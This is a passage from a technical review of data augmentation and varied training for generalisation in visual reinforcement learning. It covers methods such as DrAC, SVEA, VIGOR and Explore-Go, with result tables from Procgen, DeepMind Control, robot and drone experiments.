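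The invariance explanation still has some support. *rQdia* (Lerman and Bi, 2025) adds a penalty to DrQ whenever the critic's ratings of a whole set of actions differ between an image and its shifted copy. It reports better scores in 9 of 12 comparisons, which cover six DeepMind Control tasks at two stages of training. Invariance may therefore be part of the benefit, but the penalty also makes it harder for the critic to memorise single images, so the result fits self-overfitting as well. The manuscript is unfinished, with placeholder captions and missing tables, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

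Shifts also help outside the standard benchmarks. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to align crystals from images. Shifts significantly improved both SAC and DrM, a newer method designed to keep neurons from becoming inactive. Since shifts improved even DrM, they seem to do more than keep neurons active. Following Cetin and colleagues, the paper attributes the benefit to the effect of shifts on uneven gradients in the encoder, but it does not test this explanation.

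The clearest new evidence on the critic comes from large robot policies. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, two vision-language-action models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Both models had already learned from human demonstrations, and Grooten and Vanschoren trained them further with PPO in simulation. They froze the large part of the network that processes images and text, and trained only a new critic and the part that produces actions.

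In one set of runs, only the critic received shifted images. The shift was 10 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, proportionally about the same as 4 in 84. The image-processing layers were also fixed, so any effect had to come through the critic's estimates of how good each action was. On the training tasks, where both models had little room to improve, the success rate rose from 93.2% to 95.8% for π0.5 and from 95.4% to 96.4% for GR00T, differences small enough to be chance. On altered versions of the tasks, with changes such as a moved camera or different lighting, it rose from 73.9% to 78.9% for π0.5 and from 66.0% to 76.0% for GR00T.

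Grooten and Vanschoren augmented images by blending each one with a random photograph instead of shifting it. Whenever the actor received the blended images, its success rate fell, in most cases to below 1%. DrQ, by contrast, trains its actor on shifted images without trouble.

PPO's limit on changes to an action's probability may explain the difference. The old probability came from a clean image and the new one from an altered image, so the two could differ widely before the policy had learned anything. Grooten and Vanschoren found that PPO was discarding an unusually large share of the updates. They did not try shifting the actor's images. Shifting is a milder change than blending in a photograph, so it may not cause the same collapse. They also trained each configuration only once, because training models of this size is expensive.

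## Whether image augmentation helps on unseen levels and scenes

Training on randomly shifted images speeds up learning on the training task, but this is weak evidence that it helps on levels and scenes the agent has never seen. Experiments that measure transfer directly have given mixed results. The same augmentation can help an agent nearly solve one kind of test and ruin its performance on another, depending on whether object positions, whole layouts, or only colours and lighting change after training.

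### An obstacle in a new place

The clearest success comes from a very small game. In *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) trained agents to move a grey rectangle across the screen and over a white obstacle. The agent can move right or jump, and it clears the obstacle only if it jumps from one exact distance. Varying the obstacle's position and the floor's height gives 1,271 levels. The researchers trained agents on six levels and tested them on the other 1,265.

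An agent can earn full reward on the six training levels by learning at what distance from the obstacle to jump, or by recognising each level from the obstacle's position and memorising where on the screen to jump. Without augmentation, agents solved all six but only 36 (2.8%) of the new levels.

The researchers then placed the 60-by-60 game screen at a random position inside a black 80-by-80 image and kept it there for the whole episode. Agents trained this way solved up to 1,263 of the 1,265 new levels. They could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which they had never met in training. An agent walking towards an obstacle passes through every distance from it. With random placement, the agent sees each distance at many positions on the screen, so it can't rely on a memorised position.

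This shift moves the picture by up to a third of its width, compared with less than 5% in DrQ, and never cuts anything off. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tried replacing the dense layers with max-pooling, but unlike the shift, this did not improve generalisation. They also trained a network so that the level could no longer be identified from its hidden layer, but the agent still failed on new levels.

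The game is close to the best case for random shifts, because only positions vary and the right action depends on a distance that shifting the image preserves.

### New levels in Procgen

A new Procgen level changes the layout, the artwork and the positions of objects together. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* tested RAD, which simply trains on altered images, with PPO on three of the games. Besides cropping, the augmentations included:

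- cutout, which covers a small patch of the image in black or a random colour
- colour jitter, which adds noise to the colours
- random convolution, which passes the image through a small layer with random weights and so changes its colours and textures

These are the average scores on new levels after training on 200 levels, with three runs each.

| Augmentation | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
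| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Cutout, black | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Cutout, random colour | 3.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Colour jitter | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| Greyscale | 2.1 | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| Mirror image | 3.5 | 20.7 | 5.4 |
| Rotation | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |

In BigFish, cropping raised the score by more than half, and every other augmentation lowered it. An agent trained with cropping on 100 levels scored 5.4, higher than an agent trained on 200 levels without augmentation. In Jumper, no augmentation beat plain PPO. The paper's explanation is that the agent must find its way through new map layouts in Jumper, which probably requires memory.

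The ranking of augmentations changed when the test levels had new visual themes. In a version of CoinRun, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's themes and were tested on 1,000 levels with the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout all improved the results more than cropping did.

### How altered images bias PPO

Some of the harm in the table may come from the way RAD feeds altered images to PPO. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this changes what PPO optimises. PPO's objective, leaving out the limit on the ratio, is the average over recorded steps of

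[π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × advantage(s, a)

The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions. If *f* is the augmentation, RAD replaces this with

[π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)] × advantage(s, a)

Before the first update, the new and old policies are the same network, so the ratio of their action probabilities should be exactly 1. If the new policy's probability is computed on an altered image, the ratio can be far from 1. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 50% on the real image and 10% on a recoloured copy. The ratio is then 0.2, far outside PPO's usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, although the network has not changed. If going left turned out well, the update gets only a fifth of its proper weight. If it turned out badly, PPO's clipping removes the update, because the ratio is the same as if training had already made the action much less likely.

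Using the altered image in both the numerator and the denominator would bring the ratio back to 1 at the start, but it would still be wrong. The agent chose its action by looking at the real image, so the correction has to use the action's probability given that image.

The size of the bias depends on how much the augmentation changes the network's output. A small shift may change it little, but greyscale and random convolution can change it a lot. With these two augmentations, RAD performed much worse than plain PPO in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot. Grooten and Vanschoren saw a more extreme drop in performance with robot policies, whose success rates collapsed when PPO's actor received images blended with photographs.

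### DrAC's two consistency terms

Raileanu and colleagues' remedy, data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), leaves the PPO objective on real images and uses the altered ones only to compare outputs. It adds two penalties:

G_π = KL[ π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s)) ]

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )²

and maximises

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α × (G_π + G_V)

with α = 0.1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. If the policy is split 50–50 between two actions on the real image and 90–10 on the altered one, G_π is about 0.51. V is the critic's estimate of the state's value, so a rating of 6 on one image and 4 on the other makes G_V equal to 4. The penalties adjust only the outputs for the altered image and treat those for the real one as fixed targets.

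DrAC did about as well as PPO or better with greyscale and random convolution in those same three games, so the augmented images were not the main reason RAD failed there.

The next table gives average scores on new levels across all 16 games, after training on 200 levels. Scores are scaled so that PPO's score in each game is 100.

| Method | New levels |
|---|---|
| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 131 |
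| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 138 |
| DrAC with the policy term only | 127 |
| DrAC with the critic term only | 115 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 133 |
| DrAC, a random augmentation for each update | 103 |
| UCB-DrAC, augmentation chosen during training | 140 |

Correcting the objective added only about 7 points when the augmentation suited the game. Choosing an augmentation at random removed nearly all of the benefit.

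The averages also overstate how much the methods help. UCB-DrAC's mean improvement was 40%, but its median was 18.5%, and BigFish and Dodgeball together account for about half of the mean gain. (The paper prints PPO's Dodgeball score as 11.7, but the overall average it reports is correct only if the score was 1.7.) In Heist, UCB-DrAC scored 4.0, two thirds more than PPO's 2.4, but Keshari found that random play scores about 3.2, so even UCB-DrAC had learned little that worked on new levels.

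### Choosing an augmentation during training

For the "best augmentation" rows, Raileanu and colleagues picked the winner by its score on the test levels. Someone with a new task can't do that. UCB-DrAC avoids the problem by choosing among eight augmentations as training goes on, using only returns from the training levels. Before each update it picks the augmentation *f* with the highest value of

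Q(f) + c × √( log t / N(f) )

Q(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used *f*, *t* is the number of updates so far, N(f) is the number of those that used *f*, and *c* is 0.1. The second part, an "upper confidence bound", favours augmentations the program has rarely tried.

Suppose that after 100 updates, cropping has an average return of 5.00 from 60 uses and mirroring has 4.95 from 5 uses. The bonuses are about 0.03 and 0.10, so the totals are 5.03 and 5.05, and the program tries mirroring again. If the return drops, it goes back to cropping. The program averages only recent returns because the agent keeps improving, which makes old returns a poor guide.

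In Dodgeball, the program settled early on cropping. In Ninja, it took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter, because the augmentations had similar effects at first.

UCB-DrAC scored about 7 points higher than always cropping, a modest gain for a more complex method, given how much scores varied between runs. Two methods based on meta-learning, in which a second network learns to choose or create the augmentation, barely improved on PPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes meta-learning as not yet promising for this purpose.

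### Cropping and the agent-centred games

The best augmentation differed a great deal between games. The scores here are for new levels, with PPO first and DrAC second.

| Best augmentation | Games |
|---|---|
| Crop | BigFish (4.0, 8.7), Plunder (5.0, 9.5), Dodgeball (1.7, 4.3), StarPilot (24.7, 29.5), Heist (2.4, 4.0), Maze (5.7, 6.6), Chaser (5.0, 5.7), FruitBot (26.7, 28.2), Leaper (4.9, 5.3) |
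| Colour jitter | Climber (5.7, 7.1), Miner (8.5, 9.8), Ninja (5.9, 7.0) |
| Random convolution | Jumper (5.8, 6.6), CoinRun (8.5, 8.8) |
| Rotation | CaveFlyer (5.1, 6.3) |
| Mirror image | BossFight (7.7, 7.5) |

Raileanu and colleagues warn that intuition is unreliable for choosing an augmentation, since Ninja and Jumper look alike but do best with different ones. Still, cropping seems less likely to be the best choice when the view stays centred on the agent. It won in nine of the 16 games, but in none of the four with such a view (CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper and CaveFlyer). If the nine wins were spread at random across the games, the chance of none falling in those four would be about 2%.

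This is what we would expect if cropping helps on new levels by making the agent less dependent on absolute position, because an agent-centred view already removes much of that dependence. Trumpp and colleagues found the same division when they replaced flattening with averaging. The evidence is weak, because several of the wins are narrow and the games differ in other ways. The pattern is also consistent with Cetin and colleagues' finding that shifts help a critic learn its training task even when the camera follows the agent, since shifts may have one benefit during off-policy training and another on new levels.

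The crops in these tests could also shift the image further than DrQ's. Raileanu and colleagues added 12 pixels to each side of a 64-pixel image, so the picture could move by almost a fifth of its width. They found that this crop worked significantly better on Procgen than RAD's crop.

### New colours, and why strong augmentation destabilises a critic

Shifting an image does not show the agent new colours or backgrounds. Researchers use stronger augmentations for that, such as random convolution and overlay, which blends each image with an unrelated photograph. Training this way with DrAC makes the agent less sensitive to the background. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the background in Procgen images and measured how much the action probabilities changed, using a divergence that is zero when they stay the same. The divergence averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

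Off-policy methods have had more trouble with image augmentation. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces this to two effects on the critic.

DrQ and similar methods alter both the current state and the next one, which adds randomness to the bootstrapped target. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the critic's value estimate for the next state is 10 on the real image but ranges from 4 to 16 on recoloured copies. The target for the same transition can then be anything from 4.0 to 15.8, depending on the colours drawn. In an actor-critic method, the actor also chooses the next action from the recoloured image, which adds further error.

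The other effect is over-regularisation. Learning the task from real images is already hard. If the critic also has to fit a huge variety of altered images, errors on those images dominate its updates and make its estimates worse on real images too. Hansen and colleagues compared the estimates that fully trained DrQ agents' critics gave for the same images before and after alteration. Random convolution and overlay changed the estimates a lot, and even the small shifts these agents had trained with changed them slightly.

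Their method, SVEA (stabilized Q-value estimation under augmentation), alters the image for the critic's estimate but not for its target:

```
SVEA, CRITIC UPDATE
for each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in the batch:
    let the policy choose an action from the real next state
    target = reward + γ × (slow-moving critic's rating of that action)
    make a strongly altered copy of the current state
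    move the critic's rating of the recorded action towards the target,
        both for the real state and for the altered copy
```

The target no longer depends on random colours, and the real images keep the critic's estimates from drifting. The actor trains only on real images, but it shares the encoder with the critic, so it still benefits if the encoder learns to produce similar features for a scene in different colours. SVEA and DrAC therefore apply the same principle to different algorithms. The agent learns from rewards using real images, and is trained to produce the same outputs when those images are altered.

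### SVEA and its successors on unseen scenes

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) compared SVEA with newer methods. They trained every agent on clean images and then changed the scene in seven ways, including the colours of the agent and background, the lighting, the camera's position, and a video playing in the background. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and four from Robosuite, in which a simulated robot arm opens a door, lifts a cube, puts a nut on a peg or puts a peg in a hole. The table gives average returns in the changed scenes over ten runs.

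| Method | Augmentation | Control suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Small shifts | 626 | 41 |
| SimGRL | Shifts and overlays | 710 | 40 |
| SVEA | Strong, for the critic's estimate only | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Random masking of the image's spatial frequencies | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | Shifts, plus overlays on half of the images | 778 | 132 |

SVEA scored 16% more than DrQ-v2 on the control tasks and twice as much on Robosuite. The methods differ in more than their augmentation, so not all of the improvement is due to SVEA's treatment of the target. SimGRL also trains with overlays, and it did no better than DrQ-v2 on Robosuite.

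VIGOR applies a similar idea to an agent that plans. It builds on TD-MPC2, which encodes each image as a list of numbers and learns a dynamics model that predicts how those numbers will change after each action. TD-MPC2 chooses actions by predicting three steps ahead, so if a strange background distorts the encoding, the error can grow with every step. Without VIGOR's additions, TD-MPC2 scored only 599 and 40.

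In each training batch, VIGOR shifts every image by up to 4 pixels and blends half of them with photographs. It then trains the dynamics model *d* to minimise

‖ d(z, a) − z′ ‖²

where *z* is the encoding of the current image, which may contain a photograph, *a* is the action, and *z′* is the encoding of the real next image with only a small shift. The model therefore has to predict the same future whether or not the first image was altered. VIGOR repeats this for each step the planner looks ahead, and a second penalty keeps the encodings of the altered and unaltered versions of the same image close together.

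Park and colleagues varied the mixture on two tasks from each set.

| Training images | Control suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| Overlays only | 399 | 149 |
| Shifts and overlays on every image | 516 | 189 |
| Shifts on every image, overlays on half | 823 | 238 |

On the control tasks, putting photographs into every image worked much worse than using none. This fits Hansen and colleagues' account, in which the agent needs some lightly altered images to learn the task. On Robosuite, where the scenes change more, using shifts alone worked worst.

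Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's consistency penalties matter and the particular augmentation does not. Random convolution and frequency masking also worked well in place of overlays on three control tasks. Their conclusion is fair for the choice among strong augmentations, but using one still matters, since agents with only shifts lost about half of the Robosuite score. The penalties were just as necessary, since without them VIGOR's score on the same tasks fell to 627 on the control suite and 79 on Robosuite.

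VIGOR's lead over SRM on the control suite is also small, at 3.4%. SimGRL did best with the hardest video backgrounds, probably because its training images resembled the test images. Every method scored low on Robosuite, where VIGOR averaged 15.5 on the nut task and 35.4 on lifting. Rotating the camera also remains a problem for VIGOR, whose augmentations change how a scene looks but not the angle of view.

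### Transformations that change the right action

An augmentation gives the agent false information if it changes the correct action but leaves the recorded action the same, as mirroring can. In StarPilot with 100 training levels, mirroring lowered RAD's score on new levels from 18.0 to 13.1, and rotation lowered it to 9.7.

Rotation was the best augmentation for DrAC in CaveFlyer. The player steers a ship that can point in any direction, so rotating the whole image probably doesn't change the correct action. Mirroring was the best augmentation only in BossFight, where DrAC still scored slightly below PPO.

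Colour can matter in the same way. If a game marks dangerous objects in red and harmless ones in green, converting the image to greyscale may make them indistinguishable, and an agent that learns to ignore colour will ignore information it needs.

Cropping cuts off whatever is near the edge of the image, which might be an approaching enemy or the agent itself. To test whether hiding the edges helps on its own, RAD compared moving the image with blacking out the same borders while leaving the image in place. On Walker Walk, moving the image accounted for the improvement, and hiding the borders did very little. There is therefore a good case for placing the whole image inside a larger frame, as in the jumping game, rather than cropping it when a task has important objects near the edge.

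### KAGE-Bench: one visual change at a time

Most tests of how appearance affects an agent change several things at once. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which they could change one visual feature without changing the rewards or dynamics. They trained PPO agents on 34 pairs of settings, with ten runs per pair. The table shows the average percentage of episodes in which the agent covered the required distance.

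| What changed after training | Original scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's appearance | 76 | 60 |
| Distracting objects | 81 | 56 |
| Background | 90 | 42 |
| Colour of the platforms | 86 | 32 |
| Lighting | 82 | 16 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83 | 11 |

In the worst case, changing the background from black to purple cut the success rate from 95% to 1%. Both rates are on the high side, because Cherepanov and colleagues took the best result from any point in each run.

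A program that always moves right and jumps, whatever is on the screen, succeeds 59% of the time. After five of the six kinds of change, the trained agents succeeded less often than this on average. The game penalises every jump, and the program's return was far lower than the agents', so it is not a better player overall. But the comparison shows that the unfamiliar images actively misled the agents.

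Agents lost much less performance on new backgrounds when they had trained on more varied ones. Agents trained on three background pictures did just as well on a fourth. Agents trained on a single picture lost about nine percentage points, and those trained on a plain black background succeeded only 6% of the time when tested on 128 pictures.

Cherepanov and colleagues then tried several augmentation methods on eight of the hardest pairs. PPO with coloured cutout learned the original game perfectly and did better than plain PPO in seven of the eight changed scenes. Coloured cutout raised success from 6% to 34% with seven distracting shapes that looked like the agent, from 4% to 23% with four extra lights, and only from 1% to 3% with every hue reversed. It lowered success from 32% to 4% when the platforms changed from cyan to red, possibly because the random patches taught the agent to treat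 only cyan as a sign of solid ground.

RAD with cropping and resizing, DrQ, SVEA and CURL all failed to learn the game, succeeding in about 1% of episodes in the original scene. CURL trains an encoder to match different crops of the same image. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that shifts and crops disrupt the information about screen position that an agent needs to judge distances and time jumps.

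That explanation is plausible but untested, and the jumping game is evidence against part of it. Jumps in that game had to start at exactly the right pixel, yet random placement greatly improved the results. A shift preserves the distance between the agent and the next gap, whereas cropping and resizing can change the apparent distance. They even removed the agent from some of Cherepanov and colleagues' sample images. For PPO, the biased ratio could also have contributed.

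The failures of DrQ, SVEA and CURL are harder to interpret because these methods are off-policy, and Cherepanov and colleagues report no off-policy agent without augmentation for comparison. The cause could be the shifts, the learning algorithm or settings that did not suit the game. These agents also failed in the original scene, so their results cannot be used to judge how well shifts transfer. They show that a method with good results on control tasks may need to be tested again in a different kind of game.

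### Which augmentation helped with which change

The table below lists the trials that tested each kind of change. Arrows run from the comparison agent's score to the score of the agent with the augmentation. Scores come from the changed levels or scenes unless otherwise noted.

| What changes at test time | What helped | What did not | Size of the effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of an obstacle | Placing the whole screen at random in a larger one | Max-pooling in place of dense layers | 36 → 1,263 of 1,265 levels solved | Tachet des Combes and colleagues |
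| Procgen levels, fixed view (BigFish) | Crop | Random convolution | Crop 4.3 → 6.7; convolution 4.3 → 1.2 | *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* |
| Procgen levels, agent-centred view (Jumper) | Random convolution with DrAC | Crop with RAD | Convolution 5.8 → 6.6; crop 6.0 → 5.2 | Raileanu and colleagues; *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* |
| Colours, lighting and backgrounds in control tasks | Strong augmentation with unaltered targets (SVEA) | Overlays on every image, compared with shifts only | SVEA 626 → 726; overlays 690 → 399 | Park and colleagues |
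| Scenes around a robot arm | Shifts on every image, overlays on half | Shifts only | 113 → 238 | Park and colleagues |
| Distracting shapes in a platform game | Coloured cutout | Crop with resizing, DrQ and SVEA | Cutout 6% → 34%; the others about 1% in the original scene | Cherepanov and colleagues |
| Colour of the platforms | Nothing tried | Coloured cutout | 32% → 4% | Cherepanov and colleagues |

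## Training on more varied states and layouts instead

Augmentation only alters experience the agent already has. A shifted picture of a maze still shows the same walls, with the goal in the same place among them. The alternative is to collect more varied experience. Adding levels works if there are enough of them, as the CoinRun and maze experiments showed, but someone has to design the levels or write a generator. Without new levels, the agent can still explore more of the existing ones.

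### Random moves and wrong targets

One way to vary the training states with little extra computation is to mix random moves into the training data. Weltevrede and colleagues, who used the cross-shaped grid to show how states off the best route can keep an agent from relying on misleading cues, tried this in Four Rooms. They trained a DQN agent on 200 levels and tested it on 200 others with new doorways and goals. Adding a small share of random transitions to the replay buffer hardly changed the return on the training levels and slightly raised the return on the new ones.

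The added transitions also made the agent's value estimates less accurate. Four Rooms is small enough to compute the optimal value of every state, so the researchers measured this inaccuracy as the value error, the average difference between those optimal values and the network's estimates across all reachable states.

Bootstrapping explains why. Suppose a random move takes the agent into a corner 20 steps from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the corner is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, so the right target for the move is 0.99 × 0.83 ≈ 0.82. But if the agent has never walked from that corner to the goal, the network's highest value estimate there might be 0.4, which gives a target of 0.40. The network is then trained towards this wrong target, and it may fit it by memorising details of the picture.

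Weltevrede and colleagues therefore argue that training on more states weakens the misleading correlations in the data, but can create new ones if the targets are wrong. In this experiment the benefit was slightly larger than the harm.

### Explore first, then start the task

Their method, Explore-Go, is meant to cover many states while keeping the targets accurate. In each training episode, the agent first explores, ignoring the task's reward. It then attempts the task as usual from whatever state it has reached.

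```
EXPLORE-GO
at the start of each training episode:
    draw a random number of steps k, from 0 to K
    for k steps:
        explore, ignoring the task's reward
        keep these steps out of the main agent's training data
    clear the main agent's memory, if it has one
    let the main agent attempt the task from here
    train the main agent on these later steps only
```

If exploration leaves the agent in the far corner, the agent now has to find its own way to the goal from there. As it improves, the reward passes back along that route and the estimate for the corner approaches 0.83. Testing has no exploration phase.

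In Four Rooms, the exploring policy learned from a bonus for each action in each state:

bonus = 1 / √N if the agent has not yet taken that action there in this episode, and 0 otherwise

*N* is the number of times the agent has taken the action there in all of training. The agent earns 0.5 the fourth time and nothing for repeating the action in the same episode, so the policy learns to seek out unfamiliar places.

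Explore-Go raised the return on new levels with both DQN and PPO, although with PPO the return on the training levels was lower. Weltevrede and colleagues counted the exploration steps in each agent's total, so the Explore-Go agents trained on less data than the agents they outperformed. The result was not very sensitive to *K*. The researchers tried values of 25, 50 and 100 in episodes of at most 100 steps, and performance tended to drop when the exploration phase was very short or very long.

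The method works with PPO because it changes only where the main agent starts, so all of PPO's training data still come from its current policy. But mixing random moves into the data suits only off-policy methods.

### More exploration is not enough

Explore-Go's advantage could simply come from exploring more, so Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with two DQN agents that explored heavily throughout training and learned from everything they did. One had an exploration bonus 50 times the usual size. The other used temporally equalized exploration (TEE), in which the agent plays many copies of the game in parallel and explores a different amount in each.

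The TEE agent covered a larger share of all possible states and actions than the Explore-Go agent, but it had a much higher value error and did worse on new levels. The agent with the larger bonus explored more than ordinary DQN and had a more varied replay buffer, but its value estimates were no more accurate, and it also did worse on new levels than the Explore-Go agent.

In a closer comparison, Weltevrede and colleagues ran Explore-Go as before, except that they also put the exploration steps into the replay buffer. The value error rose and the return on new levels fell. This supports the idea that wrong targets do harm, though the extra steps also left less room in each update for data from the agent's own attempts. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off.

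### Explore-Go with image shifts, and in larger games

Explore-Go and image augmentation can work together. Weltevrede and colleagues added Explore-Go to RAD, here SAC with randomly cropped images, on two DeepMind Control tasks. They trained each agent on only 30 starting configurations and tested it on the full range. In both tasks the target stays fixed during an episode, so the agent could not find new target positions by exploring.

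Explore-Go clearly improved on RAD alone on Finger Turn, where a robot finger has to rotate an object to a target angle, but not on Reacher. When the agents received joint positions and velocities instead of images, the gain over plain SAC was slight and may have been due to chance. The Finger Turn result suggests that varied starts can add a benefit that cropping does not provide. The image experiment did not include Explore-Go without cropping, so it does not show which of the two is better alone.

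Explore-Go also helped in a first-person game built on *Doom*, in which the agent has to find a green vest in a labyrinth. The vest was in one of four places during training and one of 14 during testing. The agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but the one with it did significantly better in testing. Exploring cannot move the vest, so the benefit must have come indirectly, perhaps because the agent had seen the vest from more directions.

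Results on Procgen were much weaker. An earlier version of the work, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game, with five runs per game. It found no significant difference on new levels in 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go may have been slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. The 2026 paper leaves these results out.

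The researchers suspected that their exploring agent wasn't reaching interesting places. In the three games where the method seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so even an agent that hardly moves soon ends up in a new situation. In the other games, the exploration phase may have mostly wasted steps. Raileanu and colleagues found that cropping also helped in the same three games, so the Procgen results give little evidence that Explore-Go can help where a shift doesn't.

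### A drone that had learned one track

Exploring a level doesn't change its layout. In drone racing, the layout is what makes a new track difficult, because the gates are arranged differently. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Environment as Policy*, used PPO to train a simulated drone on an oval track with eight gates, and it then failed to finish any of the six other tracks they tested it on.

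Before this failure, the drone had only encountered the sequences of relative positions that occur on one oval. Its policy received the corners of the next gate relative to the drone, and those of the following gate relative to the next gate. Adding the same offset to every position would not have changed these inputs, so the failure did not come from absolute coordinates, and training with random coordinate shifts could not have helped.

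To remedy this, Wang and colleagues trained a second agent, using SAC, to redesign the tracks by moving their gates while the drone was learning. All 100 copies of the track started as the same oval. At each redesign, the second agent could move a gate by up to 1 metre along each horizontal axis and 0.2 metres vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. The changes accumulated, so the tracks gradually became harder and less alike.

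The second agent earned its reward by making tracks of the right difficulty. After each round of training, the program ranked the 100 tracks from easiest to hardest by how many gates the drone had passed. The agent received the full reward for tracks ranked from 50 to 90 and less towards either end of the ranking, with half the reward for a track ranked 25th or 95th.

Wang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of varying the tracks. Domain randomisation moved the gates by random amounts within the same limits. The other method chose tracks with a particle filter, a sampling technique from earlier work on walking robots. The table gives simulated lap times in seconds, and a dash means the drone never finished. Each specialist trained on the track it was tested on.

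| Test track | Specialist | Random changes | Particle filter | Adaptive changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 5.13 | 4.75 |
| Kidney | 4.26 | 4.98 | – | 4.94 |
| Big S | 9.25 | – | – | 7.51 |
| 3D Figure 8 | 5.01 | – | 5.65 | 5.86 |
| 3D Big S | 10.19 | – | – | 9.76 |
| Twist | 7.44 | – | – | 10.20 |

Random changes were enough for two of the six tracks, while adaptive changes were enough for all six. Varied layouts were therefore necessary, but the order and difficulty of the tracks also mattered a great deal. A real drone using the adaptively trained policy completed all nine laps on each track.

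The general policy was 11% to 17% slower than the specialist on three tracks and 37% slower on Twist. Wang and colleagues attribute the specialists' speed to overfitting, which is an advantage in a race on a known track. The general policy was faster on the two Big S tracks, so those specialists can't have learned the best route.

In a further test, two gates of the Figure 8 track moved from side to side at 0.6 metres per second, which never happened in training. The drone trained with random changes finished 94% of its runs when the gates moved up to half a metre either way, but none when they moved up to 1 metre. The adaptively trained drone finished every run even when they moved up to 2 metres, but only 31% when the gates moved at 0.75 metres per second.

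### A humanoid robot carrying a box

Much smaller changes can matter when a robot has to stay balanced. In *VIRGO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recordings of people handling objects. They trained two policies to handle a large box, with the same recordings and the same amount of training, but randomly altered the recorded movements for one of them.

The alterations were small. The program moved the whole recording by up to 2 centimetres along each horizontal axis and turned it by up to 3 degrees. It also moved the part where the robot handles the object, by up to 4 centimetres, and turned that part by up to 6 degrees. It then recalculated the joint angles. It left about one recording in 20 unchanged.

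| Training | Average share of the movement completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 52% | 34.4% |
| Randomised recordings | 85% | 77.4% |

Zhou and colleagues tested both policies on randomised movements, which favours the policy trained on them. The table shows that the ordinary policy performs badly with deviations of a few centimetres, but it does not show whether randomising also helps on the original recordings or on entirely new ones.

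This remedy resembles a coordinate shift because it also moves recorded positions by random offsets. But with a coordinate shift, the shifted transition goes straight into the training data, and its outcome is assumed to be right. This remedy shifts only the movement the robot should copy, and the robot then performs that movement in the simulator. If the new movement makes the robot drop the box, the training data will include the drop.

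### When training without noise works better

More variation in training does not always help. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in the ordinary version, and tested both in the noisy one. The agents trained without noise sometimes did better. The title comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors, away from the wind.

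The researchers built 60 variants of simplified PacMan, Pong and Breakout. To add noise, they listed every possible state of a game, added a small random number to the probability of each transition, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. A ghost could then occasionally jump to a cell it could not normally reach. The program drew new random numbers before each game.

In many of the variants, agents trained in the noise-free game scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained there. The researchers also changed the rules in more recognisable ways. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

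Bono and colleagues suggest that this happens when both agents try much the same actions in the same states. Where the noise-free agent did worse, the two had explored parts of the game that differed more. This is plausible, since an agent that has missed nothing important can benefit from learning without the noise. But the paper also reports a positive correlation between the difference in exploration and the noise-free agent's lead, which would mean that the noise-free agent does better when the two explore more differently. One of the two results may have the wrong sign.

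The main experiments in *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) used tables of Q-values instead of neural networks. A supplement to the preprint reports consistent results for DQN on PacMan, though each average covers 50 agents, compared with 500 in the main experiments.

These results are weak evidence against varied training as a remedy for memorised positions. The noise changed how the game responded to actions, but the walls and the board stayed the same in training and testing, so an agent that had memorised the board would lose nothing. The results do show that matching the test conditions is not always the best way to train, because variation can also make the task harder to learn. Similarly, the drones learned from tracks that gradually became harder, but mostly failed when the changes were random.

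### What new data can add, and its price

Training on new layouts can break habits that survive shifting the whole input, such as judging the goal's position from a fixed wall, because a shift moves the wall and the goal together. It also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which changes leave the right action the same.

Explore-Go gets only part of this benefit. If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, starting the mouse in more places will teach it to reach that corner from anywhere. To learn to find cheese elsewhere, it still needs training mazes with the cheese in other positions.

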